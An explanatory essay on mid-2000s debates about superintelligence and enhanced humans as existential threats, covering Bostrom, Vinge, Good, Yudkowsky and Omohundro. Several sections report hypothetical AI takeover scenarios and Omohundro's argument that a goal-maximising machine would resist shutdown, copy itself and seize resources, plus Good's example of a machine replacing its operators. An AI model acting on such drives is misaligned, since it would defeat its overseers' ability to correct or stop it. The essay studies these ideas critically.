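# Superintelligence as an existential threat in the mid-2000s, including superhumans enhanced by biotechnology

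## Superhuman minds as a subject of worry around 2005

Between about 2000 and 2008, a small number of philosophers, programmers and bioethicists argued over whether minds far more intelligent than ours could destroy humanity or cripple its future. Some meant machines, others meant people enhanced by genes, drugs or implants, and quite a few meant both. Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to exceed present human limits. Its handbook, the Transhumanist FAQ, includes the question "Will posthumans or superintelligent machines pose a threat to humans who aren't augmented?"

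Bostrom (2003), a philosopher at Oxford who wrote version 2.1 of the handbook, answered both halves of the question together, beginning with genetically modified people and reaching superintelligent machines only in the last paragraph. He thought a war between the enhanced and the rest unlikely, and reserved his concern for a single being or small group able to take over the planet. Nobody at the time seems to have found it odd to pair enhanced people with machines. Version 3.0 of the handbook, *What is Transhumanism?*, keeps the question in the same words. Its document history credits close to a hundred contributors and describes the aim as a broad consensus statement. The handbook is therefore a good guide to the views transhumanists of the period shared, though a poor guide to what other people thought.

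### The vocabulary

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these fields, so even a very strong chess program does not qualify. The definition applies whether the mind is made of silicon, neurons or anything else.

Bostrom distinguished weak superintelligence from strong. Weak superintelligence is a human intellect running faster. A brain copied onto a computer a thousand times as fast would have a thousand times as many thoughts in an afternoon, and the outside world would seem to it to crawl. Strong superintelligence is smarter in kind. Speeding up a dog's brain would not make it equivalent to a human one, and by analogy there may be insights that no human brain could reach at any speed. Bostrom added a caveat that later retellings tend to omit. A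 human who lived long enough, made no errors and had enough scrap paper could in principle compute anything that a computer can, so the line between fast and smart may be less sharp than the dog example suggests. He also thought that something as simple as larger or better connected networks of neurons might provide some of the capacities that human brains lack, which would make a biological superintelligence possible.

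A posthuman is a being whose basic capacities so exceed ours that it is no longer clearly human. It may descend from a human or be a machine from the start, and the word does not imply that ordinary humans have disappeared. Most of the enhanced people discussed in the bioethics of the period fall well short of this. A child with edited genes and an IQ of 160 would be neither a posthuman nor a superintelligence, and some writers caused a good deal of confusion by failing to distinguish between the three.

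Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. It covers any event that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Earth-originating intelligent life is a wider category than *Homo sapiens*, so a world in which flourishing posthumans had replaced us would not obviously count as a catastrophe. The definition also includes some outcomes in which humanity survives. In the FAQ, Bostrom counted as existential the case where a superintelligence serves only its programmers, or the corporation that commissioned it, because most of humanity would then never enjoy what he called the benefits of posthumanity. The definition therefore depends on a view of what our potential is, and someone who saw a posthuman future as a loss would have defined that potential differently.

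Bostrom also wrote that it would be "unduly optimistic" to put the probability of an existential disaster before we could become posthuman at less than 20%. This figure covers nanotechnology, engineered germs, nuclear war and unknown threats as well as artificial intelligence. He offered no derivation and admitted that any such estimate has a large subjective part.

Germline modification is a genetic change in sperm, egg or early embryo that descendants inherit, whereas somatic gene therapy changes only cells in one person's body. In embryo selection, a clinic tests several embryos and the parents choose which to implant, without altering any of them. Bostrom classed this as a kind of germline intervention, which is fair as far as inheritance goes, but selection is far more limited than modification because it can only pick among combinations of genes the parents already carry.

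An upload is a mind copied from a brain to a computer that emulates the brain's processes. In the version Bostrom thought easiest to describe, a machine scans the brain finely enough to record which neurons connect to which and how strongly, neuroscientists supply a working model of each type of neuron, and a powerful computer runs the resulting simulation. A more gradual version replaces neurons one at a time with implants or simulations until no brain tissue remains. Intelligence amplification means raising human intelligence with drugs, genes, implants or computers, rather than building a separate machine mind.

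### The routes on the list

The list of ways to a superhuman mind that most people worked from is in an essay by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, gave four:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as one superhuman entity;
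- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

The first three routes depend on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his dates largely on that trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He covered the biological route in one line and gave no date for it.

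The essay stood out for its long middle section on amplifying human intelligence. Vinge observed that people who talk of superhuman intelligence usually imagine an AI project, but he thought amplifying humans was very likely easier, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. Some of his suggestions were modest, such as letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, or building a brain link of 100 bits per second for stroke victims. He also proposed more radical experiments on animal embryos, reasoning that a dense grid of electrodes would do little in an adult brain but might do more if it were present while the brain was forming. He had hoped that amplification would turn out to be safer than AI, but by the end of the section he was unsure.

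Ten years later, Bostrom wrote that posthumans could be wholly artificial intelligences, enhanced uploads, or biological humans after many small augmentations that add up to a profound one. His list added the upload and dropped the network that wakes up, which he mentioned only when reporting Vinge's views. Humans could be augmented through genetic engineering, mood and memory drugs, anti-ageing therapies, neural interfaces and wearable computers, or nanotechnology could completely redesign the body instead. Nanotechnology here means machines that build things atom by atom, as the engineer Eric Drexler used the word in 1986. The finest brain scans and the neuron-by-neuron upload also required it, and Bostrom reported that well-informed people guessed the first working device would arrive around 2018, give or take a decade.

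He saw three ways to get the software for the machine itself. Programmers could copy the brain's learning rules and let the system learn from experience as an infant does. They could combine genetic algorithms (programs that breed and select other programs) with the methods of classical AI, which might produce a mind that does not closely resemble ours. Or they could upload a particular person and improve the copy. An improved upload would be both a machine and an enhanced human, which helps to explain why these writers did not treat the two as separate categories.

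### Where the worry came from

The worry was already old by 2005. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a post on the forum Less Wrong that gives a timeline of early arguments, starts with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world and called for every machine to be destroyed. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control.

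People around 2005 quoted the version of the argument that the statistician I. J. Good gave in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

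Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge's essay includes this condition when it quotes the passage, but *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) ends the quotation just before it, removing the only sign in the passage that Good saw a problem of control. Still, Good was no pessimist in 1965. He opened his paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

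His other writings are more guarded. According to lukeprog, he wrote in 1959 that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In a 1970 paper he explained that a power switch would not solve the problem, because the machine could recommend its own operators, ensure they were well paid and then replace them with robots. The same paper called for an association to study the whole question, but no one founded one for another thirty years.

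Vinge adopted Good's argument but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge argued, would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He first put the idea into print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. His name for the event, the Singularity, stuck, but it came to be used for several different claims. In the FAQ, Bostrom separated the idea that change will be abrupt from the idea that nobody can predict what follows it, since either could be true without the other.

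A second source of the worry had little to do with computers. John Leslie, an established philosopher, published *The End of the World: The Ethics and Science of Human Extinction* in 1996, and Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* (*Our Final Hour* in the United States) in 2003. Both books surveyed threats to human survival in general, and Bostrom noted that both rated the danger as highly significant. Leslie's and Rees's reputations gave the subject some standing, and readers who would have dismissed a mailing-list post about superintelligence might well have read either book.

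### Who was arguing, and where

Much of the early argument took place by e-mail. Max More and Tom Morrow launched *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in California in 1992; lukeprog dates the extropians' mailing list to 1991. The Extropians were optimists about technology and, at first, libertarians. Bostrom recalled that the quality of postings on such lists was "varied (putting it mildly)", but that the best were well ahead of anything in printed books or journals. He had taken part himself and was hardly a neutral judge, but the surviving threads support his view to some extent. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) spent two weeks debating whether humans could understand posthumans at all, or would be to them as insects are to us. Vinge joined in, as did the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then barely nineteen.

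Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted it to include transhumanists of all political views and to be academically respectable, without what some critics saw as the cultishness of earlier gatherings. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and volunteers did all the work. It published an online journal, first called the *Journal of Transhumanism* and later the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. A think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, followed in 2004.

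Two smaller organizations mattered more for the argument about machines. Yudkowsky, whom Bostrom described as an independent scholar, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. In a later statement of purpose, the institute said it did not know when an intelligence explosion would come and that it aimed to work out how to make the consequences good. In 2005 Bostrom became the first director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which gave the study of existential risk a place in a major university.

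The other side had far more public authority. President George W. Bush set up the President's Council on Bioethics in 2001 under the physician and ethicist Leon Kass, who feared that mastery over human nature would end by dehumanising us. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama, also a member, feared violence and oppression, and in 2004 he called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. Bostrom called this camp bioconservative and noted that it united religious conservatives and left-wing environmentalists against the genetic modification of humans. They worried about altered people and rarely, if ever, mentioned thinking machines, so the two sides often seemed to be worrying about different superhumans. A few people worried about both. The computer scientist Bill Joy, for example, argued in *Wired* in 2000 for giving up research into robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

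### What they had to go on

None of these writers had a capable learning machine to examine. Bostrom said in 2003 that the AI systems of the day and their near-term successors posed no threat to human existence, and no serious writer disagreed. Instead of running experiments, they estimated how much computing power would match the brain. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 synapses each, and each neuron fires perhaps 100 times a second. At ten computer instructions for every signal that crosses a synapse, matching it would take 10¹⁷ instructions per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec, reasoning from the computing power needed to match the human retina, got 10¹⁴. IBM's Blue Gene/L, then under construction, was to reach about 2 × 10¹⁴, which is twice the lower figure and a five-hundredth of the higher one. Bostrom concluded that hardware equal to the brain was probably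 not much more than a couple of decades away. He granted that the timing of the software, where all the danger lay, was harder to estimate, and the hardware calculations couldn't help with it. The debate over what a superintelligence would want, or how fast it would improve, therefore relied on analogy and thought experiments.

In the mid-2000s, some people dreaded a genetic overclass and others looked forward to genetic enhancement, but the technology did not exist. Geneticists had published a rough draft of the human genome in 2000, and it was clear that genes influence intelligence, but nobody could usefully predict a child's intelligence from an embryo's DNA. Human gene therapy was still experimental, apart from some forms of embryo screening. Bostrom expected single-gene disorders, such as cystic fibrosis, to be among the first targets, with traits that depend on many genes possibly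 following later.

Writers on human enhancement had more places to publish than writers on existential risk or AI safety, because bioethics had been a field since the 1970s. Bostrom published his work on genetic enhancement in the *Journal of Value Inquiry*, and opponents of germline modification could use law and medicine journals. But Bostrom's paper on existential risks went to the transhumanists' own journal, and Yudkowsky put his book-length treatment of safe AI design on his institute's website. "Surprisingly little work has been done in this area", Bostrom wrote in the FAQ, and the three works he could point to were Leslie's book, Rees's book and his own paper. Arguments refereed only by sympathisers can go a long time without criticism from a hostile expert, which is a reason to read these texts with some caution.

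Discussion of superhuman minds as a threat began to spread beyond its own mailing lists in 2008, when Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Rees wrote the foreword, and Yudkowsky's chapter on artificial intelligence appeared alongside chapters on asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war.

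## The view that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could end humanity

Most people who feared machines around 2005 worried that somebody would build a very capable mind, give it a goal that was wrong in some way, and have no chance to correct it. Most did not expect machines to hate us or rebel. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) listed that mistake among the ways humanity's future could go permanently wrong, beside nuclear war, engineered germs and asteroids. Later writers have divided AI catastrophes into types. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts them by how intelligent the machine is.

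### Bostrom's classification of disasters

Bostrom first classified risks on a grid of scope and intensity. A risk can affect one person, a local group, or all of humankind and its successors, and it can be endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. For a local group, a recession is endurable and a genocide is terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. He left a third dimension, probability, off the grid.

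Bostrom counted some outcomes as terminal even if nobody died. Permanent brain injury and a life sentence were terminal for an individual, in his view, because they permanently destroy the person's chance of living the life they hoped for. He applied the same reasoning to humanity as a whole.

Bostrom pointed out that we can't learn about existential risks from experience, as we do with most dangers, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. He also doubted that institutions shaped by earthquakes, wars and epidemics would cope much better. He therefore wanted people to act on their best current estimate, even if it later proved groundless. Before the first atomic test there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counted it as an existential risk because people at the time couldn't be sure. This is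 a low bar for inclusion, though he left out some hazards that seemed to him too unlikely to destroy humanity, such as supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts. He kept accidents in particle physics that seem impossible on the best current theories, so we can learn little about a scenario's likelihood from its place on his list.

He divided existential disasters into four classes, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's lines about the way the world ends.

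| Class | What happens | Where a superhuman mind comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct fairly suddenly, by accident or on purpose | A badly programmed superintelligence annihilates humankind |
| Crunch | Human life continues, but humanity never becomes posthuman | Possibly a limited machine that holds humanity back indefinitely |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arises, but it is a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable | An upload takes over, or a flawed superintelligence does, or a small group controls the first superintelligence |
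| Whimper | A posthuman civilization slowly and irrevocably loses what we value | Competition among uploads and machine minds wears it away |

Bostrom listed eleven "bangs" in rough order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, mainly as a basis for discussion. He ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear holocaust, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. Engineered germs were fifth.

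In Bostrom's example, we tell the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He described the mistake as turning a subgoal, which a mind pursues only as a means, into a supergoal, which it pursues for its own sake. Most of us would like a famous theorem proved because the proof would interest or help somebody, but a machine whose only goal is the proof has no need for anyone to benefit from it.

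He spent longer on an upload, which is a former human being. In this scenario, uploading arrives before human-level artificial intelligence. The copy keeps the person's memories, skills and values, but it is far easier to improve than a brain because it can run faster or use more hardware. If the improvements build on one another quickly enough, a single upload becomes superhuman while everyone else's abilities stay roughly the same. It could then stop anyone else from uploading, and the posthuman world would reflect the preferences of one egoist.

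In this scenario, the harm comes from a selfish person who reached superintelligence first, not from a programming error. Similarly, a small group that controls the first superintelligence could give it goals that are bad for everyone else, and the machine would work exactly as they intended. Bostrom thought shrieks had "substantial probability" and rated crunches as much less likely than bangs. He admitted that nobody can say which worlds are shrieks without first deciding what is desirable.

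In one footnote, Bostrom considers a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back forever. He questions whether this could count as a "whimper", though he probably meant "crunch", since the note is attached to his list of crunches. The machine would have to be too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself, because otherwise the outcome would be a "shriek". In another footnote, he says there is an extremely small chance of a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability, the version common in the mass media.

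Genetic engineering appears as a threat only because it could produce a deadly virus, either through terrorism or by a laboratory accident. Genetically enhanced people are not among the dangers. Another footnote helps to explain this omission by defining posthumanity as a society of highly enhanced beings that we might one day become. On that definition, a disaster would destroy our potential to become enhanced people, and failing to become them is itself a disaster.

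Bostrom's 2002 paper mentions the genetic engineering of intelligence once, as a remedy for "dysgenic" pressures, a term from eugenics that he put in quotation marks. He suggested that an advanced society might depend on having enough intellectually talented people. He wrote that intellectual achievement and fertility seemed to be negatively correlated in some places, but cited no data. If this went on for long enough, he thought, humans might evolve into a less intelligent but more fertile species. He then gave three reasons not to worry. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, although it was unsettled whether real abilities had risen with them. Parents would soon be able to give their children genes that correlate with intellectual capacity. And natural selection in humans is so slow that other developments would make the question moot. The claim about parents was bold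 for 2002, but the slowness of selection is reason enough to dismiss the worry.

Bostrom conceded in a footnote that enhancement could make evil people better at pursuing their ambitions. The footnote is attached to a passage that recommends pursuing intelligence augmentation as vigorously as possible.

### Competition among minds that copy themselves

Bostrom's "whimper" scenario could happen without anyone making a mistake or being wicked. He set out the argument in eleven steps and called it a suggestive narrative rather than a proof.

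The argument starts from the claim that evolution does not always favour richer forms of life. Our existence is weak evidence that it does, because any creature able to ask the question would find a similar history behind it. Human evolution continues, but slowly, mainly because we take at least fifteen years or so to reproduce. Evolution among uploads and machine minds would be very fast, because they could copy themselves almost instantly whenever resources were available, and could alter themselves in advance if they foresaw where competition was heading.

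Such a process may reward things quite different from what we care about. Bostrom used "hobbyists" for agents who spend some of their resources on things that are unproductive, or not as productive as possible. We value play, which presumably evolved because it helped our ancestors survive. But the activities that help future minds survive may not be ones we would value, and may not involve any consciousness.

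The hobbyists' fate depends on property rights. If these are almost perfectly enforced, hobbyists can keep what they own, but their share of total wealth shrinks. If their wealth grows at 9% a year and their rivals' at 10%, both get richer, but from an equal start the rivals own nearly a hundred times as much after 500 years. Bostrom thought even this might be a whimper if enough potential were lost. He also thought such enforcement would be hard to achieve over cosmic distances. Without it, the more efficient types take over the hobbyists' resources and the hobbyists die out.

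A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but it would then lose ground to any society that didn't, so the policy works only if every society adopts it. Bostrom concluded that the only solution may be a singleton, a world order with one independent decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could contain a great variety of groups and individuals, and his examples were a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence. He left open whether one would form.

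The early steps, about speed of reproduction, follow fairly directly from what software is. The argument depends most on the idea that the things we value will be a large enough competitive disadvantage, for long enough, to matter. Bostrom put this as a possibility and gave no argument that it was likely. He also went from the need for coordination to the need for a single agency without asking whether treaties among several powers might be enough. Still, the argument makes a dominant mind's goals more important, since such a mind could prevent what Bostrom called a whimper if its goals were good, but would bring about a bang or a shriek if they were bad.

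### Human motives as a special case

Bostrom referred readers to Yudkowsky's work at the Singularity Institute for an explanation of how a machine's goals could go wrong. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) is a near-book-length account of how to design a benevolent mind, which Yudkowsky called a Friendly AI. He covered the subject again in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2007), which he had drafted in August 2006. When he announced the chapter, he called it the new standard introduction and asked for links to the older work to point to it instead.

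Both texts argue that people project human motives onto machines. In an example from the 2001 version, someone punches an AI on the nose. A human who gets punched feels a rush of adrenaline and makes a fist without thinking. A young AI might only note that a fist had hit its nose, ask whether the punch was necessary for some reason, and decide to stand somewhere else next time. To decide to hit back, it would have to work out that the human meant to do damage, that the two were in something like opposing positions in a game, and that a blow now would make people less likely to hit it later. Humans skip this reasoning because evolution gave them the reflex. Such reflexes are complicated machinery, and Yudkowsky argued that complicated machinery does not appear in a program by itself.

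Yudkowsky also argued that selfishness comes from evolution and that a designed mind need not have it. Natural selection acts mostly on individuals, so every human drive centres on the individual. A designed mind, without that history, might know a great deal about itself and maintain its own parts because they are useful, yet give its own welfare no special weight. Yudkowsky thought this was good news, because an unselfish machine would not be a slave whose own interests were suppressed, and so would have no hidden selfishness that could emerge later.

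In the later chapter he used genetics to explain why we make this error so readily. If an adaptation needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, the chance that an individual has all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The adaptation would almost never work, so selection could not build on it. Complex machinery must therefore be practically universal in a species that reproduces sexually. Humans share the same basic emotions, and we predict each other quite well by imagining ourselves in the other's place. While our ancestors were evolving, every powerful intelligence they met was another human, so they had no need to recognize when this method fails.

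The chapter also cites a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. They recruited people who firmly said that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once. When these people retold stories about God, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group heard matching stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth, and made the same mistake, though to a lesser extent. The result shows how easily people fall back on a human model while following a story. It does not show what goals real machines will have, or that a specialist with years to think would make the same mistake.

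Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as a huge map on which humans occupy a tiny dot. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. The picture is persuasive against anyone who says that intelligence brings kindness, ambition or boredom. It is less persuasive as a forecast, because engineers do not choose minds at random from the map. An uploaded human mind would start inside the dot, so this part of the argument hardly applies to it.

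Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the name "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" to the jump from what a mind could do to what it will do, as in the argument that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, so the future will be full of huge cheesecakes. Another of his examples was the argument that we should not build a powerful AI because it could wipe us out. He thought it pointless to ask what "AIs" in general will want. The task, in his view, was to design one particular mind and show what it would want, much as engineers can design a particular bridge and show that it will hold a 30-ton truck, even though they can't say whether an arbitrary heap of steel would.

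### From a harmless goal to a lethal one

If a machine need not share our motives, its goal could be almost anything, even something trivial. Bostrom's best-known illustration is in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip factories. The example is now told in several versions. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, the machine is managing production in a factory when it is given the goal. GiveWell thought such a specific scenario unlikely and treated it as an illustration of a more general way to fail.

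Yudkowsky gave a more everyday version in 2001. Someone builds a system to control a city's traffic and gives it the single goal of reducing congestion. The system might start running over pedestrians to raise average speeds. An ordinary traffic controller, with no fanaticism about traffic, could do this if it lacked the idea that running over pedestrians is bad.

Yudkowsky argued that harmful side effects of this kind are not just a matter of luck, because many different goals go wrong in the same way. He called a subgoal convergent if it would help with many different final goals. A mind with almost any goal will do better if it is more capable, so it will want to improve itself. It will also want something that shares its goals to exist in the future. Another mind with the same goals would do just as well, but its own survival is the simplest way to ensure this.

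Matter and energy are useful for many goals too. A machine might become only very slightly surer of its answer to a question by turning the whole solar system into computers. But if its goals give no value to the solar system as it is, it would do so even for that tiny gain, because it would lose nothing it values. A machine with a seemingly harmless goal could therefore kill us without being hostile, if nothing in its goals gave it a reason to spare us.

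The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the fullest case for this view in papers from 2007 and 2008, the better known being *The Basic AI Drives*. He modelled an advanced machine as an agent that assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much it values that outcome, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. This is the action *a* that maximises the sum over outcomes *s* of P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*), where P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *s* if the agent takes action *a*, and U(*s*) is the utility of *s*.

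A robot that values only winning chess games would win no more games if someone switched it off, so it would favor actions that keep it running, other things being equal. More computers would let it win more games, so it would also favor acquiring other people's computers. If someone changed its utility function so that it no longer cared about chess, it would win fewer games in the future, so it would judge the change to be bad by its current standards. Omohundro concluded that, without special precautions, such a robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract them.

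The argument makes the strong assumption that the machine consistently maximises something, and real machines might not. Omohundro replied that a self-improving machine would tend to become more like his model over time, because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources by its own standards and would have reason to repair itself. That is plausible for a machine that already has fairly coherent goals and the freedom to rewrite itself, but less so for one whose behaviour is a collection of habits.

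Yudkowsky reached a more relaxed conclusion from similar premises. He thought convergent subgoals were "not a killer problem for Friendly AI", because a subgoal matters only as a means to the main goal. A machine that seeks resources to promote human welfare has no reason to take apart humans to get them. He also noted exceptions to the subgoal of self-preservation. A machine with a goal it can finish permanently has no use for survival afterwards, and one whose goal is to shut itself down will not protect itself at all. The two men don't really contradict each other, since Omohundro described what happens by default and Yudkowsky thought a good design would avoid it, provided the designers get the goals right.

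### How designers might get the goals wrong

In his chapter, Yudkowsky divided the possible failures into technical and philosophical ones, though he admitted that the distinction was not sharp. In a technical failure, the code does not work the way its programmers think it does. In a philosophical failure, they build the wrong thing, so the machine would help nobody even if it worked perfectly.

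Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure is an AI with communism programmed into it directly. The idealists who first spread communism believed that it would make everyone better off. If they had built a machine with communism as its supergoal, it would have pursued communism for its own sake, not as a means to human welfare. If communism then made people miserable, the idealists could change their minds, but the machine, like the solar-system calculator, would have no reason to. Yudkowsky blamed the error partly on a lack of technical knowledge, since a programmer who thought in terms of decision theory would see the difference between the end and the means. His example of technical failure is a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to have machines learn to recognise human happiness.

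One obvious fix, telling the machine to do what we mean, requires software that can work out what we mean. Yudkowsky treated writing that software as a major technical challenge in itself in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a later essay that opens with the same warning as the chapter.

In 2001 he had thought that good design could make up for most mistakes. He separated three problems: getting a machine to make a particular decision correctly, getting it to learn what friendly behaviour is, and getting it to want to learn. He considered only the last unique to Friendly AI. If a machine wants to learn what its programmers really meant, it will treat errors in its instructions as things to correct. Without that want, no list of rules will be enough. His ideal was a machine that would do the right thing even if all its programmers had defined the right thing wrongly.

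The two texts differ in tone. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that it would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" to give a machine a mathematical conjecture as its only supergoal. A clever machine might still fail to foresee a harmful consequence, but he expected this to become rarer as machines grew more intelligent. He also expected plenty of harmless errors of this kind to appear in the laboratory first, and did not think we would be "blindsided". By 2006 he was warning that researchers might create artificial intelligence by piling up algorithms that worked, without deeply understanding the whole, and then simply believe that the result would be friendly. He thought the problem of designing a Friendly AI was probably solvable, but that nobody would get around to solving it in time.

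Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a companion chapter for the same book, argued that if the world ended, the main cause might be mistaken beliefs rather than malice. He observed that hardly anybody wants to destroy the world, and that even greedy companies and reckless scientists need it to survive so they can make profits or get tenure. He thought errors of judgement deserved their own chapter because the people who caused an extinction would most likely not expect it.

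### What the argument takes for granted

A machine with lethal goals is dangerous only if it can carry them out. Bostrom's paragraph on the badly programmed superintelligence treats this ability as an assumption: "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". He did not argue for it there, though he suggested in the upload scenario that a superhuman mind could rapidly invent new technologies.

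Yudkowsky argued for this view. He thought that people underrate intelligence because the word makes them think of the difference between Einstein and an average person, when they should think of the difference between a person and a mouse. Social skill, business sense and the other abilities we tend to contrast with book-smarts also come from the brain, and humans have far more of them than chimpanzees do. Intelligence let humans defeat lions without better claws, by changing the terms of the contest, and lions could not have foreseen this from humans' soft bodies.

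This is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence can't compete with guns or money, since people used intelligence to invent both. It is weaker evidence about a single machine, because humans came to dominate other animals over tens of thousands of years, in large numbers, with each generation building on what the last had learned. A new superintelligence would face opponents who already had armies and power stations and could read its source code. Whether it could overcome them depends heavily on how fast it could improve itself, which these arguments about goals do not settle.

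The argument also assumes that the machine would keep its goals. A common objection was that a sufficiently intelligent machine would rewrite its own code and discard the goals its makers had given it. Yudkowsky replied that being able to do so is no reason to do it. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not now want people to die. Bostrom made a similar point in the paperclip paper, arguing that a friend who tries to become someone who wants to hurt you was never your friend. The same reasoning applies to bad goals, so a machine whose goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to change it.

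The reply covers only deliberate changes to a machine's goals. A machine that tried to keep its goals might still damage them by accident while improving itself. Engineers check chips with 155 million transistors by guiding a computer through a formal proof that the design is correct. Yudkowsky hoped that a true AI might be able to check its own modifications with similar reliability, but nobody had shown how to do this for a goal.

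All three writers also assumed that a machine's goals would be fairly tidy, with one at the top and everything else serving it. Yudkowsky thought that any AI able to act in the real world would have to work towards goals, since otherwise its actions would cancel each other out. Yet in the 2006 draft he described separating a mind's motives from its capabilities as useful but anthropomorphic. This is awkward for the rest of the argument, because the phrase "a superintelligence with the wrong goals" relies on that separation.

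Some of Yudkowsky's other premises were deliberately pessimistic. He wrote that someone planning the finances of a toll bridge should assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer should assume ten times as much, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a designer of Friendly AI should assume that the machine will become superintelligent within weeks or hours, that its makers will get no second chance, and that it could hide its thoughts if it tried. These are sensible safety margins, and a designer can adopt them without believing them. But Yudkowsky also said that he considered an extremely rapid rise the most likely outcome, so it is not always clear which of his premises are safety margins and which are predictions.

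### The odds they gave

Very few people assigned probabilities to these risks. Bostrom described a direct way to calculate humanity's chance of success, which was to give each possible disaster a probability, add the probabilities, and subtract the total from one. This is correct if no two of the disasters can both happen, which is a reasonable assumption when each of them is final. He didn't do the calculation, and ranked the disasters instead of giving them probabilities.

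He did give a personal opinion. He wrote that setting the chance of an existential disaster below 25% would be misguided, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. This covered all kinds of existential disaster together, with no date by which one would happen. In the FAQ he put the floor at 20% without explaining the difference. The difference should matter little, since he thought that even a chance of about 1% would deserve serious attention.

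He also considered whether we can trust our sense of what is plausible. Most of what people see of the future comes from films and novels, and a film in which everyone suddenly dies without warning is not very entertaining. He suspected that we therefore overrate dramatic futures, such as heroes holding off robot warriors, and underrate dull ones. His own solar-system calculator scenario has no villain and is over quickly, so this bias would lead people to underrate it.

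Yudkowsky gave no probability of catastrophe in either of his main texts, but he said how much a small one should count. A few million lives depend on a city's traffic controller, and billions would depend on a superhuman AI. On a strict count of lives, so a 0.1% chance of the superhuman AI should weigh as much in our planning as the certainty of the traffic controller. He added that he did not strictly follow this arithmetic himself. This kind of reasoning lets a scenario dominate the discussion however unlikely it is, so it is especially important to know where the probability came from.

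The nearest thing to a collective estimate comes from a conference on global catastrophic risks that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford in July 2008. Participants guessed the chance of various disasters before 2100, and Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published the median answers in the *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. For superintelligent AI, the medians were 10% for killing at least a million people, 5% for at least a billion, and 5% for human extinction. That the last two figures are equal suggests respondents thought a superintelligence that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone.

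Only nanotechnology weapons were rated as likely as AI to cause extinction, at 5% each. The estimates were 4% for all wars combined, 2% for the worst engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear war and 0.05% for the worst natural pandemic. The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%, close to the FAQ's minimum, though the two are not quite comparable because extinction is a narrower category than existential disaster.

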